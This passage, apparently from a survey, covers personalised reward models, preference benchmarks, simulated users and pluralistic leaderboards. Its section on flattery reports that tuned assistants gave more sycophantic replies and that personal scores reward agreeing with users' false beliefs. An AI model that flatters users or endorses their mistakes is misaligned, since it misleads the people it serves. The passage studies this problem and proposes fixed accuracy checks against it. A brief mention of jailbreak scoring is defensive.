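The method can find strong differences in preference. When the researchers planted two groups with opposite preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that it could miss weaker preferences, or ones that the model's representation of the text captures poorly. PRISM may also be poorly suited to detecting differences in taste, because its makers told the models to keep replies under 50 words, as Kirk and colleagues explain in *PRISM-X*. That limit leaves little room for users to disagree about length, the most common source of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

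An earlier personalised method, LoRe, seemed far more accurate than it was because of a formatting bug. Its released code stored each preferred reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred reply from the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the existing reward model.

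In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results. Their reward model reads a user's earlier choices, describes what the user seems to want, turns that description into weighted criteria and scores answers against them. They tested it on real users' choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. All the methods below start from the same eight-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena | Accuracy on PRISM |
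|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| LLM judge given the user's past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| One Bradley–Terry reward model for everybody | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, combining 16 scorings for the user with 8 based on similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The shared Bradley–Terry model beats PAL by about ten points on Chatbot Arena and seven on PRISM, so comparing P-GenRM only with personalised rivals such as PAL would greatly overstate the benefit of personalisation. P-GenRM beats the shared model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM. Some of this gain may come from reasoning about the answers before scoring them, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't do.

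Another result is better evidence that the user's own history helps. When P-GenRM used only the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%. Adding similar users to the user's own scorings helped at first, but going from 8 similar users to 16 lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%. P-GenRM always gives the two sources equal weight, whereas shrinkage would rely more on the user's own data as it accumulates. The test data were also filtered for users and questions suited to personalisation, so the gain on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

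The choice of baseline matters just as much when people test the assistants themselves. In *PRISM-X*, participants compared four small assistants without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated an assistant tuned on everybody's past judgements 4.3 points higher than an untuned one, and an assistant tuned to the individual participant 5.8 points higher. About three quarters of the gain came from pooled data, though the remaining 1.5 points from individual tuning were statistically significant. A fourth assistant, which had a description of the participant in its instructions, scored 3.6 points below the untuned one, largely because its replies were shorter.

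### Personalized RewardBench

Benchmark builders can also construct pairs of answers that differ in how well they suit a user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts with 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question comes with a rubric of about five points the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" answer that followed the rubric and a "rejected" answer that deliberately avoided it.

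Five annotators divided the answers among themselves and scored each from 1 to 5. Answers they found faulty went back for rewriting (156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second). The table gives the range of average scores across the three topics.

| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
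| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit to the user's rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the pairs differ only in personal fit is nearly right, but the rejected answers are also 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful. The check relied on annotators who read the rubric, and the users never said which answer they preferred.

Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate reward model, with 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. The models received no information about the user in this test, so these figures don't measure how well a model adapts to a user. The models did better than the 50% expected from guessing because answers that suit a particular person are often better by general standards too. Style may also have helped, since simple classifiers using only style features, such as the frequency of words like "the" and "of", picked the chosen answer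 61% to 65% of the time.

When Gemini 3 Flash received the actual rubric, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. But general reward models were less accurate when given ten of the user's related past questions than when given nothing. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict a rubric from those past questions, which removed the loss of accuracy and often produced a gain. Better use of the history could raise accuracy from 76% to at most 98%, and the limit may be lower because a user's past questions may not reveal what they want from the answer to a new one.

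A benchmark is more useful if reward models that score well on it also produce better assistants. To test this, the researchers used six reward models to guide a small assistant. In one test, the assistant wrote 16 answers and the reward model picked the best. In the other, the researchers trained the assistant with the reward model. An LLM judge then scored the answers against each user's rubric. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 in the first test and 0.37 in the second. For accuracy on the Chatbot Arena and PRISM comparisons that P-GenRM also used, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.14.

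Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts downstream performance. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. One model, InternLM2-1.8B, also has a large effect on the result. It came last on the benchmark but second in both downstream tests, and without it the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. The researchers reply that each accuracy figure comes from hundreds of pairs, which makes each figure precise but doesn't add models to the comparison.

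### Invented users and substitute judges

Many studies test personalisation without real users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from a 2025 conference. Eighteen used synthetic data about users, 17 used LLM judges, and only two ran studies with real end users.

These substitutes measure different things. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants long conversations with 100 invented people, then used an LLM judge to check whether the assistants followed those people's preferences. This tests whether an assistant identifies and remembers a preference, but not whether anyone likes the result. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats text that matches an author's own writing style as the preferred text. That suits a program that drafts the author's emails, but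 people don't necessarily want their questions answered in their own writing style.

*PRISM-X* directly compares real and simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographic details and their written descriptions of themselves and what they wanted from an AI. The simulated users' overall ranking of the four assistants was almost the same as the real users'. But even when GPT-4o read a participant's own conversations, it identified that participant's favourite assistant only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 69% for the participant's own ratings. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, the figure fell to 32%, and it ranked the first assistant in its list best 45% of the time and the last only 7%. Simulated users can therefore estimate an average ranking but miss most of the differences between individual users' preferences.

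LLM judges have the same difficulty with real users. Balepur and colleagues built a tool that adapts research reports to a scientist's interests, and it did well with synthetic users and LLM judges. Twenty-one researchers then tried it and found 73% of its output satisfactory. No LLM judge predicted these verdicts better than always guessing the more common one. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared a judge given listeners' profiles with 47 real listeners. For 17% of the episodes, the judge reported a match where the listener found none.

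In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that people rated personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, although LLM judges widely rated them better. The users came from existing conversation datasets, so other people had to judge on their behalf, and the study doesn't show how the original users would have rated the answers.

### Flattery and false beliefs

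A score that follows a user's judgements will also reward answers that flatter the user or repeat the user's mistakes. In *PRISM-X*, a language model scored replies from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The tuned assistants' replies scored 0.5 points higher than the others'. Among replies of similar length, participants' ratings rose by 2.25 points on the 100-point scale with each extra point of sycophancy. Concrete, specific content had about twice that effect.

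Defenders of personalisation can reply that scores based on pooled ratings have this problem too. The increase of 0.5 points covers both tuned assistants, one of which learned only from pooled data. This reply works well for general flattery but less well for false beliefs. If half of all users believe a false claim, an answer that endorses it pleases them and annoys the other half, so it gains nothing in a pooled score. But its personalised score is high for every user who believes the claim.

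*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), which used an LLM judge to compare generic and personalised replies, only partly supports this worry. Personalisation made models more emotionally accommodating, but its effect on their independence of judgement depended on their role.

Simulated users may hide an assistant's sycophancy. In *PRISM-X*'s conversations with real users, the assistant tended to be more sycophantic after a more sycophantic user turn. With simulated users, it became less sycophantic after such turns. Evaluators who want to detect sycophancy need real users, and should ask them to judge an answer again after seeing the facts.

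### Stereotypes and privacy

An evaluator with little data about a user may fall back on the user's age, sex or nationality. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists this kind of profiling among the risks of personalised models because it categorises people without their consent.

Shrinking estimates towards the average of a user's group, instead of the population's, improves predictions for most members, but a user who differs from the group average has to supply more judgements to be scored correctly. Suppose group membership accounts for half of the taste variance, so T within the group is 0.5. By the shrinkage formula, the weight on the user's own data after four judgements is then 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33 instead of 0.5. The user needs 72 judgements to reach a weight of 0.9, twice as many as when shrinking towards the population average.

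Demographic facts also seem to add little. On a sample of PRISM comparisons, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 correctly predicted users' choices 62.4% of the time with no information about the users, 63.3% with demographic details, and 64.2% with users' own descriptions of how an AI should behave.

Profiles inferred from conversations can stereotype people as well. Zhang, Liu and August examined inferred traits that human annotators had doubted and classed 54% as overgeneralisations, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" because they once asked for a translation. Many of these mistakes can be fixed. In a small test with 250 traits, a checking program flagged unsupported ones for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. But even a correct trait can be irrelevant to the question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026)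 gives the example of a user who asks what to buy a moody cat for Valentine's Day, where it doesn't matter that the user enjoys lively gatherings at home.

Collecting more evidence about a user helps when the evidence is weak, but it makes the privacy problem worse. *Puda* (2026) reports that sharing less private data generally led to weaker personalisation. Personalisation was scored by an LLM judge, whose scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the average of eight human raters.

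The most useful evidence about a user's preferences is sometimes less intrusive. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that use people's stated preferences or ratings at 74 out of 100 on average. Methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. A leaderboard with separate scores could let users apply their own weights on their own devices, so nobody else would need to store those weights.

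### Comparing systems when standards differ

If every user has a personal standard, two assistants' scores may differ just because different people rated them.

This is a reason to have the same users judge both assistants on the same questions. The evaluator can find which assistant each user prefers, then report the share of users who prefer each one. How harshly a user grades has no effect on this share, and an assistant that adapts to its users gets credit for doing so. However, each user must supply enough judgements for a reliable verdict, and the per-user rankings from Chatbot Arena showed how noisy a few dozen votes can be. Evaluators can also publish a shared score beside the personal ones for readers who need a single comparison.

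### Fixed accuracy, personal style

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose three tiers of limits on personalised models. National or international rules set restrictions that nobody can switch off, the company that provides the model may add its own, and users adjust the model's behaviour within those limits. The framework is about what models may do, but evaluators can use the same structure by scoring factual accuracy the same way for everyone and personalising the rest of the score.

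Suppose a fifth user, Eve, believes the wrong answer in the running example and rates it 6, the long correct answer 5 and the short one 4. A purely personal score would rank the wrong answer first. If answers must pass an accuracy check before preferences count, the wrong answer is excluded, and Eve gets the long correct answer while Ana still gets the short one.

A milder version replaces the pass mark with a large weight on accuracy that is the same for every user. With the weight of 0.5 used for Ana and Cleo, an accuracy score of 1 instead of 5 lowers an answer's total by two points, but a user who likes its other qualities enough could still score it above an accurate answer. A pass mark prevents this, but someone has to decide which errors are serious enough to fail an answer, so that a misspelled name doesn't count as much as a wrong dose of medicine.

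Under either version, reliable sources or people other than the user have to establish the facts. An accuracy check won't catch all flattery, because an assistant can praise a poor business plan without stating anything false, or mention only the facts that favour it. Evaluators therefore need a second fixed check for unwarranted praise and for missing facts that would change the user's decision.

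An answer can be missing different facts for different users, as when someone with high blood pressure asks the coffee question. The standard is the same for everyone, but the evaluator needs to know about the user's health to apply it.

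## Rankings and reports that show disagreement

Operators of public leaderboards often lack the evidence about each user that personal scores require. They publish one page for everyone, including readers who have never voted. They can still order the models so that the top ones suit more than one kind of user, or publish figures that show how much users disagree.

### Two populations with the same votes

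*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations of users who rank six models, a to f. In the split population, 60% of users rank them abcdef, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The mixed population has ten equal groups, with the rankings abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda and acdfeb.

In both populations, each of the 15 pairs splits 60–40 in favour of the model that comes first in the alphabet. A Bradley–Terry fit depends only on these results, so it ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f in both cases. Suppose a reader tries the top three. These models include each user's favourite in the mixed population (a for 50% of users, b for 30% and c for 20%), but they are the three worst models for 40% of users in the split population.

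No analysis of the pooled votes would solve this, because any top three leaves out some model, and that model could be the first choice of 40% of users. Suppose 40% of users share a ranking that puts it first, another 40% hold exactly the opposite ranking, and the remaining 20% rank the models alphabetically. The two larger groups cancel out on every pair, so the votes again split 60–40 in alphabetical order. To rule this out, an analyst needs several comparisons from the same user.

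### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a test of fairness from research on electing committees. A set of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside the set, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k models in the set. The idea is that a group with more than 1/k of the users is large enough to claim one of the k places. A whole ranking is stable if its top k models form a locally stable set for every k.

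In the split population, the test gives these results:

| Top of the ranking | Largest share who prefer one excluded model to all of these | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 40% | 50% | Passes |
| a, b, c | 40% | 33% | Fails |
| a, b, f | 0% | 33% | Passes |

If a, b and f are the top three, every user finds their favourite among them. A leaderboard could therefore keep a first and b second, but it would have to move f from last place to third.

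Perfect stability isn't always possible. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires the share to be below 1/k, and gives an example with six candidates and cyclic preferences in which no committee of three is stable. Researchers therefore also study approximate stability, which multiplies the limit by a constant.

### How the algorithm chooses the models

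The algorithm uses a stable lottery, which is a random choice among sets of equal size. Its probabilities ensure that, for any model, a random user prefers that model to everything in a randomly drawn set with a probability of at most 1 divided by the size of the set. To choose k models, the algorithm works in rounds:

1. Sample users and find an approximately stable lottery over sets of about k/2 models.
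2. Pick the set from the lottery that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user is satisfied if the best model in this set is at least as good, by that user's ranking, as the best model in a randomly drawn set at least a quarter of the time. The algorithm estimates this by asking the user to compare models from several drawn sets.
3. Set the satisfied users aside, which leaves at most about a quarter of them.
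4. Repeat the process for the remaining users with a set half as large, and continue until the k places are full.

The method guarantees that at most about 16/k of users prefer any one excluded model to all k chosen ones. This limit is the sum of the limits from each round. A satisfied user who prefers an excluded model to the chosen set also prefers it to a random set at least a quarter of the time. The first lottery limits such preferences to 2/k, so at most 4 × 2/k = 8/k of users can be satisfied and still prefer the excluded model. The next round covers a quarter as many users with half as many models, which adds at most 4/k. Later rounds add at most 2/k, 1/k and so on, for a total of 16/k.

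Jiang, Munagala and Wang devised the method in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019) for voters whose full rankings are known. Haghtalab and colleagues adapted it to samples of users who each make a limited number of comparisons. According to *A few good choices* (2025), later work has lowered the factor for full rankings from 16 to 9.82 and then to 5.03.

The guarantee is too weak to help a typical reader. For a top ten, 16/k is 160% of users, which rules nothing out. To produce a full ranking, the algorithm chooses sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and lists them one after another. This raises the factor from 16 to 64, so the guarantee rules nothing out for the first 64 places. Haghtalab and colleagues also propose a simpler version that adds one model at a time for users who are still unsatisfied. It has no strong guarantee, and the evidence for both versions comes from experiments.

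### Experiments with simulated users

Both experiments used simulated users. Each user's ranking was drawn from a Mallows model as a random variation on one of several central rankings. In this model, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair it reverses relative to the central ranking. At a dispersion of 0.1, each reversal makes a ranking ten times less likely, so users' rankings stay close to the central one, while at 0.9 they vary widely.

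The first experiment used invented central rankings of 20 models. The algorithm's sets were stable, but sets taken from the top of the Bradley–Terry ranking were not stable at many sizes when the dispersion was 0.1 or 0.5.

The second experiment took its central rankings from Arena's votes. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking of 20 leading models to each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and assigned simulated users to each category in proportion to its votes. The overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed for the top four and top five at a dispersion of 0.1, and for the top five at 0.5. Both new ranking methods passed at every cutoff.

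The published rankings suggest a reason for the failures. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came sixth overall but first in two categories, which supplied 17% and 13% of the simulated users. Their combined 30% exceeds the limits for a top four (25%) and a top five (20%) but not for a top three (33%). The finished Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and was the second choice in the larger category. The second choice in the smaller category, a version of ChatGPT-4o, came second overall. Most of these users would therefore find their second choice in the top two. Under local stability, they still count as left out, because the criterion doesn't measure how much they prefer one model to another.

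The experiment also treats each prompt category as a type of user. Real people ask about many subjects, so the results don't show that Arena's voters divide into such groups.

### Inconsistent users and long questionnaires

The algorithm assumes that each user has a fixed ranking of the models and always votes according to it. But the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested that people choose the answer they usually prefer only about four times out of five, even when shown the same answers.

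This much inconsistency could hide a large minority. Suppose an analyst asks everyone in the split population to compare f once with each of a, b and c. A user who prefers f picks it all three times with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, and a user who dislikes f does so with probability 0.2³ ≈ 0.01. The analyst would find that 0.4 × 0.51 + 0.6 × 0.01 ≈ 21% of users prefer f to all three, although the true figure is 40%. The top three would then pass a test they should fail. Repeating the comparisons would reduce the problem but make the questionnaire longer.

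The questionnaire is already long, given that Chatbot Arena's early data average fewer than three votes per user. In one simulated run that chose five models, the algorithm sampled 18,540 users, who made a median of 38 comparisons each and at most 98. In example runs on the Arena-based simulation, the method with the guarantee needed a median of 24 comparisons per user from 39,080 users, while the simpler version needed a median of 5 from 74,150 users.

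Existing votes can't supply the missing data, because the algorithm chooses each pair based on earlier answers. The public data from 2025 also omit voters' identities, as Moondra and colleagues note, so nobody can link one person's votes. A recruited panel would be more realistic. HUMAINE had 23,404 participants, so researchers can find enough people, but collecting dozens of comparisons from each would cost far more.

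### Scores that depend on the prompt

Another design gives models different scores for different prompts. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which Evan Frick and colleagues introduced in 2025, predicts each model's Bradley–Terry score from the prompt. Suppose one model leads another by one point on coding prompts and trails it by one point on poetry prompts. The first model should win 73% of the coding comparisons and 27% of the poetry ones. An ordinary leaderboard with equal numbers of each would show a tie.

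This is useful to someone who knows what they want to ask, and it can work with existing votes because it doesn't need to identify voters. Arena's *Introducing Max* describes a similar approach. Max predicts which model will handle each prompt best, based on more than five million votes, and sends the prompt to that model. An early version came first on Arena's overall leaderboard.

Prompt-dependent scores capture differences between questions, but not between people who ask the same question. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev all sent the same prompt, so the short and long answers would still tie. The prompt helps only if it contains a clue about which answer the user would prefer, such as "explain this briefly". Leaderboards for particular subjects have the same limitation. In November 2025, Arena added one for expert-level prompts and eight for occupational fields. The medical leaderboard can show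 which models do well on medical prompts, but not whether doctors and patients prefer different ones.

### Distributions instead of single scores

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and assumes that users' scores follow a normal curve. The other assigns probabilities to a series of evenly spaced scores. Both learn from ordinary comparisons:

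P(a beats b) = probability that a random score for a exceeds a random score for b

To measure how much hidden context matters, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. They used a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. With the other version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

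The method therefore detected that the combined data mixed two standards. But an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and unmixed data in the other, so the value is hard to interpret without a comparison. The hidden difference also came from the raters' instructions rather than their tastes.

Developers can use the distribution to avoid answers that some raters would strongly dislike. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful reply. When they scored answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution instead of the mean, the second version gave the harmful reply the higher score in 13.4% of cases, down from 32.1%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. For matters of taste, however, this rule would let a small group of unhappy users lower the score of an answer that most people like.

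Comparisons alone don't determine how wide the distributions are, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves every predicted vote unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and prove that adding two rating thresholds is enough to determine the widths. For example, if 84% of users would rate an answer at least 3 and 16% would rate it at least 5, then on a normal curve these thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the mean. The mean is therefore 4 and the standard deviation is 1. In their experiments, the threshold labels came from other reward models and LLM judges, so the method still needs a test with users' own ratings.

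A normal curve also fits a divided population poorly. If half of users rate an answer 4 and the other half rate it 6, the curve peaks at 5, a rating nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that ratings of the same answer in HelpSteer2 often form separate clusters, though some gaps will appear by chance because each answer has only a few ratings. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) finds that models trained to predict the whole distribution of ratings can identify contested items without being trained on the variance, but a model trained directly on the variance did slightly better in one test on offensive language.

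Even perfectly measured rating distributions for each answer can't show which answer each user prefers. Suppose that in one population, half of users rate the short answer 6 and the long one 4, while the other half do the reverse. In another population, half rate both answers 6 and the other half rate both 4. Each answer has the same distribution of ratings in both populations, but only the users in the first prefer one answer to the other.

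### A report on the running example

Arena's readers can add columns for rank spread, total votes, price, licence, developer and maximum context length, as Arena's *March 2026* (2026) explains. None of these columns shows how much voters disagree. A five-line report on the four users' ratings could show how much those users disagree. Its last line assumes that the users rated the answers again a week later and gave the same ratings.

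| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean rating | Short 5, long 5, wrong 2 |
| Standard deviation after removing severity | Short 1, long 1, wrong 0 |
| Share who like the answer best | Short 50%, long 50%, wrong 0% |
| Annotator pool | Four users, asked for their own preferences |
| Repeat consistency | Four out of four preferred the same answer again |

The two correct answers have the same mean rating, and the shares show that users are divided between them rather than indifferent. The spread shows how far apart their ratings are, but only after correcting for each rater's severity. In the raw ratings, the standard deviations are 1.6 for the short answer and 0.7 for each of the others. The short answer seems more divisive than the long one only because Ben, the most generous rater, likes it and Dev, the harshest, doesn't. The wrong answer also seems to divide the users, but they differ only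 in how harshly they rate.

The entry for the pool should include the number of raters, how the researchers recruited them, and whether they gave their own preferences or followed a guideline. If the four users are a sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer the short answer is 7% to 93%. With 400 users and the same split, it would be about 45% to 55%.

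Only the last line shows whether the users' preferences lasted. If all four had reversed theirs in the second week, it would read zero out of four.

A report on whole models would need the same entries, calculated over many questions. It would also need separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, so that readers can apply their own weights. Calculating the share of users who prefer each model would require many votes from each person.

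Researchers also need to plan ahead if they want to measure whether people repeat their own judgements. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, people in Arena's 2025 data almost never compare different pairs of models on the same prompt. The data also doesn't identify voters, so researchers can't check whether one person's choices are stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) included such a check. Its annotators rated the similarity of pairs of answers, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The study also included pairs of identical answers to catch careless raters, and annotators gave these the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements.

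A report should show how consistency varies across all raters, including those excluded from the main results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a position paper by Ghafouri and colleagues, found that annotators in PluriHarms fall along a continuous range, with no clean division between good and bad. Any cutoff is therefore a choice, and readers can judge its effect only if the report gives both the means and the shares with and without the excluded raters.
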